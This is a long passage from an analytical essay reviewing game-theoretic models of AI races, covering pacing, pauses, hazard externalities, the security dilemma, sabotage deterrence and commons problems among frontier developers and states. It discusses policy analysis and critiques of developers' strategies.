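Below the cutoff, a promise to pace permanently cannot hold without outside enforcement. A developer that races at full speed never falls behind its rival, so the rival cannot raise the hazard above its level in a joint race, and a slower rival only increases the developer's profit. Racing therefore guarantees the developer at least the payoff from a joint race, which is more than pacing offers. This argument leaves open whether the two will race without interruption, which Fudenberg and Koh show only for developers that discount the future heavily. If α is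 0.25 and β is 0.15, their result requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to more than 85 per cent a year.

Above the cutoff, pacing can last, but racing may also be an equilibrium. If a rival never slows down, the leader can stay at the safety level for a while, which postpones the danger but lets the rival close in. Each unit of capability that the leader gives up gives it 1/(1 − g) years without hazard and lowers the logarithm of its profit by α. The leader therefore keeps racing unless λ exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 15 per cent a year when α = 0.25. If both developers slow down, the same unit lowers the logarithm of each one's profit by only α − β, because each also gains from the other's restraint.

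| Hazard per year | Equilibria | What a developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Racing only | It races, since it gains by breaking any agreement to pace. |
| 6% to 15% | Racing and pacing | It paces if it expects its rival to pace, and races if it expects its rival to race. |
| Above 15% | Pacing only | It slows down when it is ahead, even if its rival never will. |

The middle row is a stag hunt, and a developer that tries restraint there can lose little. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up only 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

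Under pacing in this model, only the leader slows down, while the developer that is behind runs at full speed until it has caught up. Restraint also has to begin early enough, because developers that are already above the safety level must pause and wait, and the models they have built remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 10 per cent in the example, two evenly matched developers will pause if safety can catch up within about 3.4 years. If it needs longer, they do better by continuing to race. A call for a pause is therefore less likely to succeed the further safety work has fallen behind.

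Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because developers give up less growth by keeping to the safety level. Raising g from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the first cutoff from 6 to 3 per cent. Developers in this race model cannot do safety work themselves, so it predicts how fast they advance but not how thoroughly they test an AI system before releasing it.

### What a rival cannot see

Developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see the model only once it is deployed. A developer that stops pacing can then race unnoticed for a time L. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first developer has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can never close.

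In the example above, the paper's formula implies that developers keep pacing despite a lag of up to 8 months if the hazard is 6.5 per cent a year, 17 months if it is 7 per cent and about six years if it is 10 per cent. Above 15 per cent, the lag makes no difference. Below 6 per cent, even full transparency would not help, because a developer would rather race in the open than pace. So the model predicts that secrecy undermines pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

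Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator of AI models, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their research from within. This result assumes that a system creates no hazard until it is deployed. That is doubtful, since the METR report they cite on hidden capabilities is about the risks of AI agents that companies use internally.

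Anthropic's conditions for a pause, as quoted in Lawfare, include each developer verifying "that the others have actually stopped". A developer in the middle region of the table would ask for this, but so would one that did not want to stop and expected that nobody could meet the condition.

Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two developers that can't restart once they stop. The hazard ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than a developer would if it expected its rival's technology to stay where it is. A developer that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster.

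With fast detection, both developers eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in detection. Better monitoring can backfire for a while if each suspects that the other may be the kind of company that never stops. Such monitoring reassures a developer that its rival will notice if it stops first, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped.

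Agreements between countries to pause AI development face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later can reach the capability level at which development was paused sooner, leaving other countries less time to respond. Inspections that were frequent enough in the first year may be too infrequent by the third. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* leaves out this effect because it assumes a developer's top speed is constant.

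### The prize and the hazard externality

The contest for market leadership can make a developer go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. So can the hazard externality, which is the part of the disaster risk from its extra speed that falls on others. Gan (2026) tries to measure both effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three developers each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to capability research during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any one developer ruins all three.

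The calculation rests on what Gan calls the value of a month, which is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A developer accepts the delay only if this value reaches a certain hurdle. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, nobody loses ground to a rival, so the only cost of waiting is the discount rate, r, which is 0.25 per cent a month. A developer deciding alone faces a much higher hurdle:

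Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

N is the number of developers. With three developers, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so a delay must save three times as much hazard to be worthwhile to it. The second term represents the contest between them. κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. With κ at 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level.

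| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The developers still reach the end of the takeoff period because total compute in this model doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold in 69 months. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the best result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

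The contest's share of the danger depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 per cent, leaving only 39 per cent of the reduction to the contest. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed were tripled, including the better odds of winning the prize.

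One developer's restraint achieves little in this model. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three developers. Most of it comes from the restrained developer's own share of the hazard, because the chance would still fall to about 61 per cent if its rivals did not react.

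Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a believable commitment to caution makes rivals slow down too. Gan finds that rivals may either slow down or speed up in response to a small amount of restraint. With three developers, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a developer keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. His main calculation sets the prize at exactly three times that amount.

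If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all three would advance together, and none could get ahead by doing more research. Each developer's research would also move the entire industry's frontier, so it would weigh the full hazard against the full gain from earlier arrival. Both forces would disappear, and developers would choose the same pace as under a common rule without anyone imposing one.

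This goes much further than the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, in which outsiders learn how capable a developer's models are but not how to build them. It depends on complete and immediate publication. Gan acknowledges that a delay would bring back part of the contest, that private research would give developers a reason to speed up again, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The result describes what would remove the incentive to race, but developers are unlikely to publish this way by themselves because they would have to give up the advantage they are racing for.

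Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so every developer gains as much as before from going faster, and in the model the race does not slow down. Audits might still reduce the danger by leading developers to do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but developers would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

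Better safety work can lead developers to move faster in both models. In one, it encourages pacing, and developers that pace speed up when safety advances faster but never go beyond the safety level. Gan's model has no such level, and when safety research becomes more productive, developers offset between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain by racing faster.

### Where the calibration breaks down

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and sets κ at whatever value makes them choose that share. The discount rate and the size of the prize are assumptions as well. The model therefore calculates how long a common rule would stretch a race that is already assumed to take 18 months.

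Discounting and the hazard externality can't fully explain why developers would spend half their compute on research, so the rest is attributed to the contest. Actual developers also do research because better AI models bring in revenue straight away. The race model leaves this income out, and if the income explains part of their haste, the estimate of the contest's share is too high.

The estimate also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls from 65 to 44 per cent, which makes the hazard externality the larger force. Below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality would push developers to spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize for leading. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.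 Those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but a reader who accepts them has no reason from this model to blame the contest.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, a threshold within the 9-to-18-month range of the AI Futures Project's own published median forecasts. Gan can still keep κ at its original value in these cases. Developers then put 95 per cent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90 per cent of the gap.

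### When shared ruin cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which is that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two players are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a system that works and is worth V. With probability 1 − π the system causes a disaster that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

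- **Deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Coming second:** −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A player prefers to go first whenever πV exceeds I.

Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, π is 80 per cent and D is 400. The expected payoff is 80 − 80 − 10, or −10, for deploying first and −80 for coming second. Each player would rather deploy first than second, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D doubles to 800, the payoffs become −90 and −160, so going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of values of V in which a player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 112.5 when D is 400, and from 12.5 to 212.5 when D is 800. A worse disaster therefore widens this range without stopping either player from deploying.

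Players who distrust each other's safety work have even more reason to hurry. If a player believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 110 when D is 400, and to 150 when D is 800. Among players with this distrust, those most worried about disaster would be the most eager to deploy first.

The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying first only with coming second and omits the case in which neither player deploys and both get 0. If its rival is going to wait, a player in the example gets 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying, so waiting is the best response. The full game is a stag hunt, in which the size of the disaster matters. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. With D at 400, a player should wait only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will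 wait. With D at 800, it needs to be only 28 per cent sure.

Tan defends the narrower comparison by arguing that the race is already under way and that a rival will accelerate by default and can't be deterred. He explains the contrast with Abraham and colleagues in the same way. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first, but in his view their model describes players who have not yet decided whether to race.

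The same assumption separates Tan from Fudenberg and Koh. In their model, a developer that slows down can expect its rival to respond, and a leader that slows down directly reduces the hazard, because the danger comes from the most advanced system. Their model also has no final deployment that leaves the loser with nothing. In Tan's model, one player's restraint changes neither the rival's decision nor the chance of disaster. Tan's bleaker result is therefore most plausible for the last stage of a race, when both sides are close to a decisive system and neither has time to respond to the other. It is less convincing for today's successive releases, in which a developer that loses one round still earns money and competes in the next.

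Even when states are competing for a decisive lead, the risk of disaster can deter both from racing if restraint lowers that risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make their systems as safe as possible. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest. If the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the prize, both pause out of self-interest. If it is less severe, the outcome may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. When the two are almost level, both tend to race. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that states are moving towards a pause, but these are little evidence of how a government would weigh the risk against losing its position.

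Better information about rivals also has a less favourable effect in Tan's model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. Reliable monitoring helps early in the race, because a leader that knows its rival is years away can take its time. Near the end, a laggard that learns from monitoring that it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example, with D at 400, the loser would have to receive 47 per cent of the prize to keep both sides from deploying too early. The alternative is a deposit that a player forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the damage to each player, or 800, eight times the value of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum for an existential disaster, though a smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployments.

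Tan supports his model by observing that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, when expert warnings of catastrophe were loudest. Developers that put the hazard below the first cutoff in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would also have sped up, so the observation does not favour either model. A serious accident that the industry survived would be a better test. If it raised developers' estimates of the hazard above the cutoff, they could start pacing without any new law under Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan predicts that such an accident would change little unless governments responded with liability or prize-sharing, and that it would make developers who trust only their own safety work speed up even more.

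## The security dilemma: racing out of fear of a rival

Like Tan, W. G. Nicholson left out the case in which neither side acts, in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, that Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did, and that the advantages might cancel out if both did. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the memo and notes that this omission strongly biases the analysis. Nicholson also called the British line defensive and the Russian one offensive, and a Russian officer would presumably have reversed the labels.

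The political scientist Jervis called a situation a security dilemma when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast. No world government can enforce promises between states, so even states that are content with what they have may arm against each other. How severe the dilemma is depends on two variables, which combine to give four situations.

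| | Offence and defence look alike | Offence and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Most dangerous. States have to arm heavily, and others cannot tell why they are arming. | States can choose arms that threaten nobody, but these protect them poorly, so aggression remains a danger. |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without threatening others very much. | Safest. States can buy good protection that alarms nobody. |

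Offence and defence are hard to tell apart in AI. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, and a large training run looks the same from outside whatever its owner plans to do with the result. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage, because nobody knows how much harm a country or company with a lead of several months could do to the others.

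Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma was how much a state loses if it shows restraint and its rival does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait to see what other powers would do because the sea protected it, while Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, could not. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. When the United States debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

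### Fear and gain

A developer may rush out of fear, for gain, or both. We can measure each motive from the payoffs in the two-developer game. Fear is how much rushing raises a developer's payoff when its rival rushes, and gain is how much it raises the payoff when the rival is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 1, since rushing raises the payoff from 1 to 2 against a rival that rushes and from 3 to 4 against a careful one. In the stag hunt fear is still 1, but gain is −0.5, because rushing alone yields 2.5 instead of 3. A developer in a stag hunt therefore has no reason to rush unless it expects its rival to rush.

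A developer with proof that its rival is being careful no longer has to fear that the rival will rush, but it may still rush for what it could gain by winning. Fines, liability and shared winnings reduce that gain, but a developer that expects its rival to rush anyway may still rush to protect itself. A policy aimed at the wrong motive can therefore fail even if governments carry it out well.

The two motives should also lead to different behavior. A developer that wants the prize doesn't want to lose it to anyone. One that fears its rivals should race harder against a company it distrusts than against an equally strong company it trusts, and should be willing to admit inspectors if its rivals do too. How a developer responds to a growing lead is poor evidence of its motive, because both kinds of developer may relax when their rivals fall behind.

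One motive can also replace the other. Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first helped to start the American programme. Albert Einstein later said that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues). The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up, but the project continued and tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States had other reasons to want one, including the war against Japan.

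### How sure a developer has to be

In the stag hunt, each developer gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 2.5 and the careful one gets 1. Let p be the probability that developer A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoffs are:

- **Careful:** 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- **Hasty:** 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

If p is the probability A gives to B being careful, being careful is at least as good for A as rushing when 1.5p ≥ 1, so A stays careful only if p is at least 2/3. A developer that is 60 per cent sure its rival will be careful will therefore rush, even though it would most like both of them to be careful.

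The threshold rises with how much a developer loses by being careful while its rival races. If the payoff from being careful alone is 0 instead of 1, a developer has to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will be careful, and if it is 1.5, 50 per cent is enough. Jervis gives the example of white residents of Rhodesia, who would stay if most others stayed but wanted to be among the first to leave if there was an exodus. He argued that a proposal to guarantee a fair price for the property of those who left would make residents more likely to stay, because leaving late would no longer be so costly. Sharing the winnings of an AI race could reassure developers in the same way.

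Small doubts can destroy restraint because each developer has to consider its rival's doubts as well as its own. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that any given developer will rush whatever happens. Otherwise, it will be careful only if its confidence that its rival will be careful meets some threshold. This threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent, and the rival doesn't know it. A developer can be at most 85 per cent sure that its rival will be careful, so one with a threshold above 85 per cent will rush. That lowers the chance of a careful rival to 74 per cent, so developers with thresholds above 74 per cent will rush too. Two more rounds of this reasoning lower the chance to 52 per cent and then 4 per cent, which is below every developer's threshold, so they all rush.

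If the initial doubt is 10 per cent, nobody's threshold is high enough to start this process, and restraint can last. At 11 per cent, restraint collapses completely. The process consists only of reasoning, so it can happen before either developer has done anything. An outsider who sees both rush could easily conclude that both wanted to rush.

### States racing to AGI

For states, the threshold might depend on the advantage of rushing alone and the expected damage. When the game in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is a stag hunt, the algebra implies that a country should be careful if the probability that its rival will be careful is at least the advantage divided by the damage. With an advantage of 2, the threshold is again 2/3 if the damage is 3, but only 1/10 if the damage is 20.

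A greater danger lowers the threshold only if both countries recognise it. The model assumes that both have the same information and estimates, and that exactly one of them will build AGI. It also assumes that governments direct their companies and can always speed up by taking resources from risk reduction. The assumption of shared estimates matters most for the forecast. If one government puts the damage at 1 and the other at 3, the first will rush whatever its rival does. If the second knows this, it will rush too, even though it would have kept to an agreement with a government that shared its view. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint needs common knowledge of the risks and ways to check what the other side is doing.

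The model also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ordinary AI progress brings income until it does. Suppose the advantage of rushing alone is 2 and the damage 1, which would be a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. Suppose also that each country earns 1 per round while both are careful, 0.8 while both rush, and 1.2 if it rushes alone. If each would respond to a breach by rushing from then on, the model's formula implies that restraint can last while the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50 per cent. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice and answer a breach, so slow detection does the most harm near the end of a race, when AGI may arrive before anyone can respond.

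*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds a reason for haste that the RAND model lacks. Its model has two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. Whoever deploys successfully ends the race, so a state may deploy a risky system to stop its rival from deploying an even riskier one, as well as to win.

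Partial progress on safety can therefore increase the danger. In one of the numerical examples in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version causes a disaster in less than about 17 per cent of attempts, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits as well. Research that lowers the danger of each attempt from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 can therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the states are already taking the greatest risk available. By contrast, greater enmity increases the danger wherever it changes the result, which is why Stafford and colleagues expect Russia to take greater risks than Britain would to catch up with an American weapon.

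A leader may be able to reassure a laggard by sharing knowledge with it. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. Money would not work, because the laggard could take a single payment and keep racing, while a leader paying in instalments would stop once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has reason to keep honouring the bargain. If the prize is large, the bargain works only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they renounce nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and only nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also help to explain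 this.

### When information about a rival calms a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that more information about what a rival is doing helps only when the rivals turn out to be far apart, even if fear of the rival comes from not knowing. They illustrate this with four cases.

Secrecy worsened the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union by letting the side that was ahead believe it was behind. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Khrushchev meant to discourage the Americans, but without proof of a Soviet lead, his boasts had the opposite effect. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Four years later,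 the United States had more than 1,000.

The opposite happened with Sputnik, the first satellite. Before its launch in 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, so he sped the programme up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. In the fourth case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries know how far they are behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

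These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are weak evidence for the theory as a whole. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of secrecy and gap to illustrate the model, so other cases might have fitted less well. For AI, the model suggests that inspections would ease a race with a clear leader and might intensify a close one, at least if a small lead is enough to win. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments without revealing how capable its models are.

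### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer a harsher answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. If every major power expects this, none should try for such a lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

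Suppose successful sabotage leaves a state that rushes alone in the prisoner's dilemma with 1 instead of 4. If sabotage works more than one time in three, rushing alone is worth less on average than the 3 each state gets from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. The threat of sabotage also reduces fear, because a careful state loses less to a rival that cheats if it can stop that rival. Jervis considered this the best situation, where states lose little if a rival exploits them but a lot if cooperation breaks down, and he thought mutual deterrence came close to it.

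The comparison with nuclear weapons is also the part of the proposal most open to criticism. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, using evidence about work that the rival is probably hiding and that may look like ordinary commercial research. The state could act too late, or act against a project that didn't exist. Sabotage might also delay the rival by only a few months, since developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere and their staff would still know how to build them. And bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, which makes the threat hard to believe.

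Jervis's argument also suggests that a state that hides its data centres or moves them underground to protect them from sabotage will look as if it is preparing to pull far ahead of its rivals. Those rivals would then have a reason to strike before the protection was complete.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities and permit some inspection. If states would sabotage a threatening project anyway, these measures could make mistakes less likely. But they require rivals to agree on what a bid for dominance looks like, and the technology makes that difficult.

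### The careful developer's reason to lead

Companies can also race because they fear what a less careful rival would build. Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company calls its work a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

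Two developers that both reason this way can end up in a prisoner's dilemma even if neither cares about money. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. Hurrying multiplies the risk from a developer's system by 1.5. A developer that hurries alone has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first. If both hurry or neither does, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the overall chance of disaster as a developer would estimate it, first under these assumptions and then if it thinks its rival's system is as safe as its own.

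| | Distrusts rival, rival careful | Distrusts rival, rival hurries | Trusts rival, rival careful | Trusts rival, rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 20% | 38% | 10% | 14% |
| **Developer hurries** | 18% | 30% | 14% | 15% |

A developer that distrusts its rival does better by hurrying, whether or not the rival hurries. If both hurry, each estimates the danger at 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if both are careful. A developer that trusts its rival does better by being careful in either case. The technology is the same in both halves of the table, and only the developers' opinions of each other differ. Two distrustful developers each believe the other is three times as dangerous as themselves, and at most one of them can be right.

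In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that this reasoning has led Anthropic astray. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, and that their sincerity made it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay ahead. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

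Zarkesh also suggests that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors may not be an independent judgement. The more charitably the company views them, he writes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". It therefore has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, and so do employees who see themselves as altruists and would find it painful to learn that their work had done harm. If he is right, good news about a rival will have less effect than the table suggests, because a company that relies on distrust to justify its acceleration will find reasons to discount the news.

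A second former employee, Jacob Coxon, described similar reasoning two months earlier. He had worked on the initial training of models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, a Russian-language report on his resignation letter, he thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it better but concluded that someone else would build the technology if they did not. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. That is evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right about other people's motives. Both men had decided to leave, and colleagues who stayed may see the same decisions differently.

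Some of Zarkesh's evidence also fits his argument poorly. He credits Anthropic with unilateral sacrifices, including admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. We would not expect a developer to delay the run if it were certain that its rivals would exploit any pause. Either Anthropic trusted its rivals more than he suggests, or it thought it could tolerate the delay.

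Zarkesh wants developers to agree on a way to slow down together. He thinks this will take trust even with outside evaluators, because every measure of progress is imperfect and favours somebody. He praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its base models predict text without any assurance that others would do the same, but acknowledges that OpenAI may prefer a limit based on those figures because it would benefit. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zarkesh also calls on the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to talk to each other directly, and that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. Talking can help in a stag hunt, but in the left half of the table the rival would have to show that its safety work is good as well as promise to be careful.

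### Whether talk of a race creates one

A developer can fear a race that does not exist. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous whether or not there is one, because it makes rivals feel insecure, discourages them from talking to each other and may lead them to start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence, and that believing in such a race could start one.

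The stag hunt shows how this could happen. A developer that is 70 per cent sure its rival will show restraint will be careful. If a year of speeches about the race makes it only 60 per cent sure, it will rush, even though the payoffs haven't changed. Jervis describes a further step, in which a person who voices suspicion makes others suspect him, which gives him more reason to be suspicious of them.

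In a prisoner's dilemma, however, talk of a race doesn't change what developers do, because rushing is the best response to any belief about the rival. People who call race talk self-fulfilling are therefore assuming that each developer would prefer restraint if it could count on its rival to show restraint too. Anyone who thinks the prize is large enough to make rushing worthwhile whatever the rival does should regard the talk as a result of the race rather than a cause.

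In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), AI researcher Katja Grace questions the payoffs. She compares developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice, so the best choice may be to walk slowly even if somebody else starts to run. The right half of the table above has this structure. The usual reply is that developers don't believe they are all equally likely to break the ice. A developer that thinks its rival is much more likely to break it will want to get across first, so the choice again depends on whether its distrust has any basis.

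Others reply that the race is plainly under way. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls the United States and China leading powers in a race that is likely to intensify. Abraham and colleagues cite a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. China has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it could pursue that goal by spreading existing AI through its economy. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be concentrating on this while the United States concentrates on frontier models. The case for a race between American companies is stronger than the case for one between the two governments.

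In the stag hunt, a developer that wrongly expects its rival to show restraint gets 1 when it could have had 2. One that wrongly expects a race gets 2.5 when it could have had 3, so it loses only half as much. But its careful rival then gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Developers therefore have too little reason to check whether their fears are justified, because most of the damage from an unjustified fear falls on the rival.

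## Commons problems: risks and resources that developers share

Developers that don't fear one another or care who wins can still harm each other if they all depend on something that any of them can damage. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known description of this problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps everything it earns, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone who uses the pasture. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding cows, although all of them would do better if they all kept smaller herds.

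### How far developers overshoot

Suppose that each of N developers earns b for every unit of AI it deploys, where a unit might be a thousand customers using a model that has not finished its safety tests. Together they deploy X units, which cause total damage of (d/2)X². Doubling deployment therefore quadruples the damage, which the developers share equally.

At any level X, one more unit adds dX to the total damage, but the developer that deploys it bears only dX/N. It keeps deploying until its share of the extra damage equals b:

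- **Acting alone:** b = dX/N, so X = Nb/d
- **Acting jointly:** b = dX, so X = b/d

Five developers therefore deploy five times as much as would be best for them as a group. With b = 10 and d = 1, they would jointly choose 10 units, earn 100 and suffer damage of 50, leaving each with 10. Choosing separately, they deploy 50 units, earn 500 and suffer damage of 1,250, so each loses 150. When two developers choose separately, the damage equals their earnings, and when three or more do, they would all be better off deploying nothing.

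In this version of the model, one developer's restraint does not reduce total deployment. If it deploys five fewer units, the next unit becomes less damaging for the others, so they deploy five more. The excuse that somebody else would do it anyway is then exactly true, but only because every unit earns the same amount. If each extra unit earns less than the one before, rivals replace only part of what a careful developer gives up.

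The forecast also depends on who bears the damage. If five developers together bear a tenth of it and the public the rest, they deploy 50b/d when acting alone. An agreement among them would cut this to 10b/d, still ten times the best level once everyone's damage counts (leaving aside any benefit to users). If all the damage falls on outsiders, developers have no reason to limit deployment and nothing to gain from an agreement. This is ordinary pollution, usually remedied by liability and regulation. The hazard externality in race models arises when the damage falls on the developers themselves.

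### Overuse and undersupply

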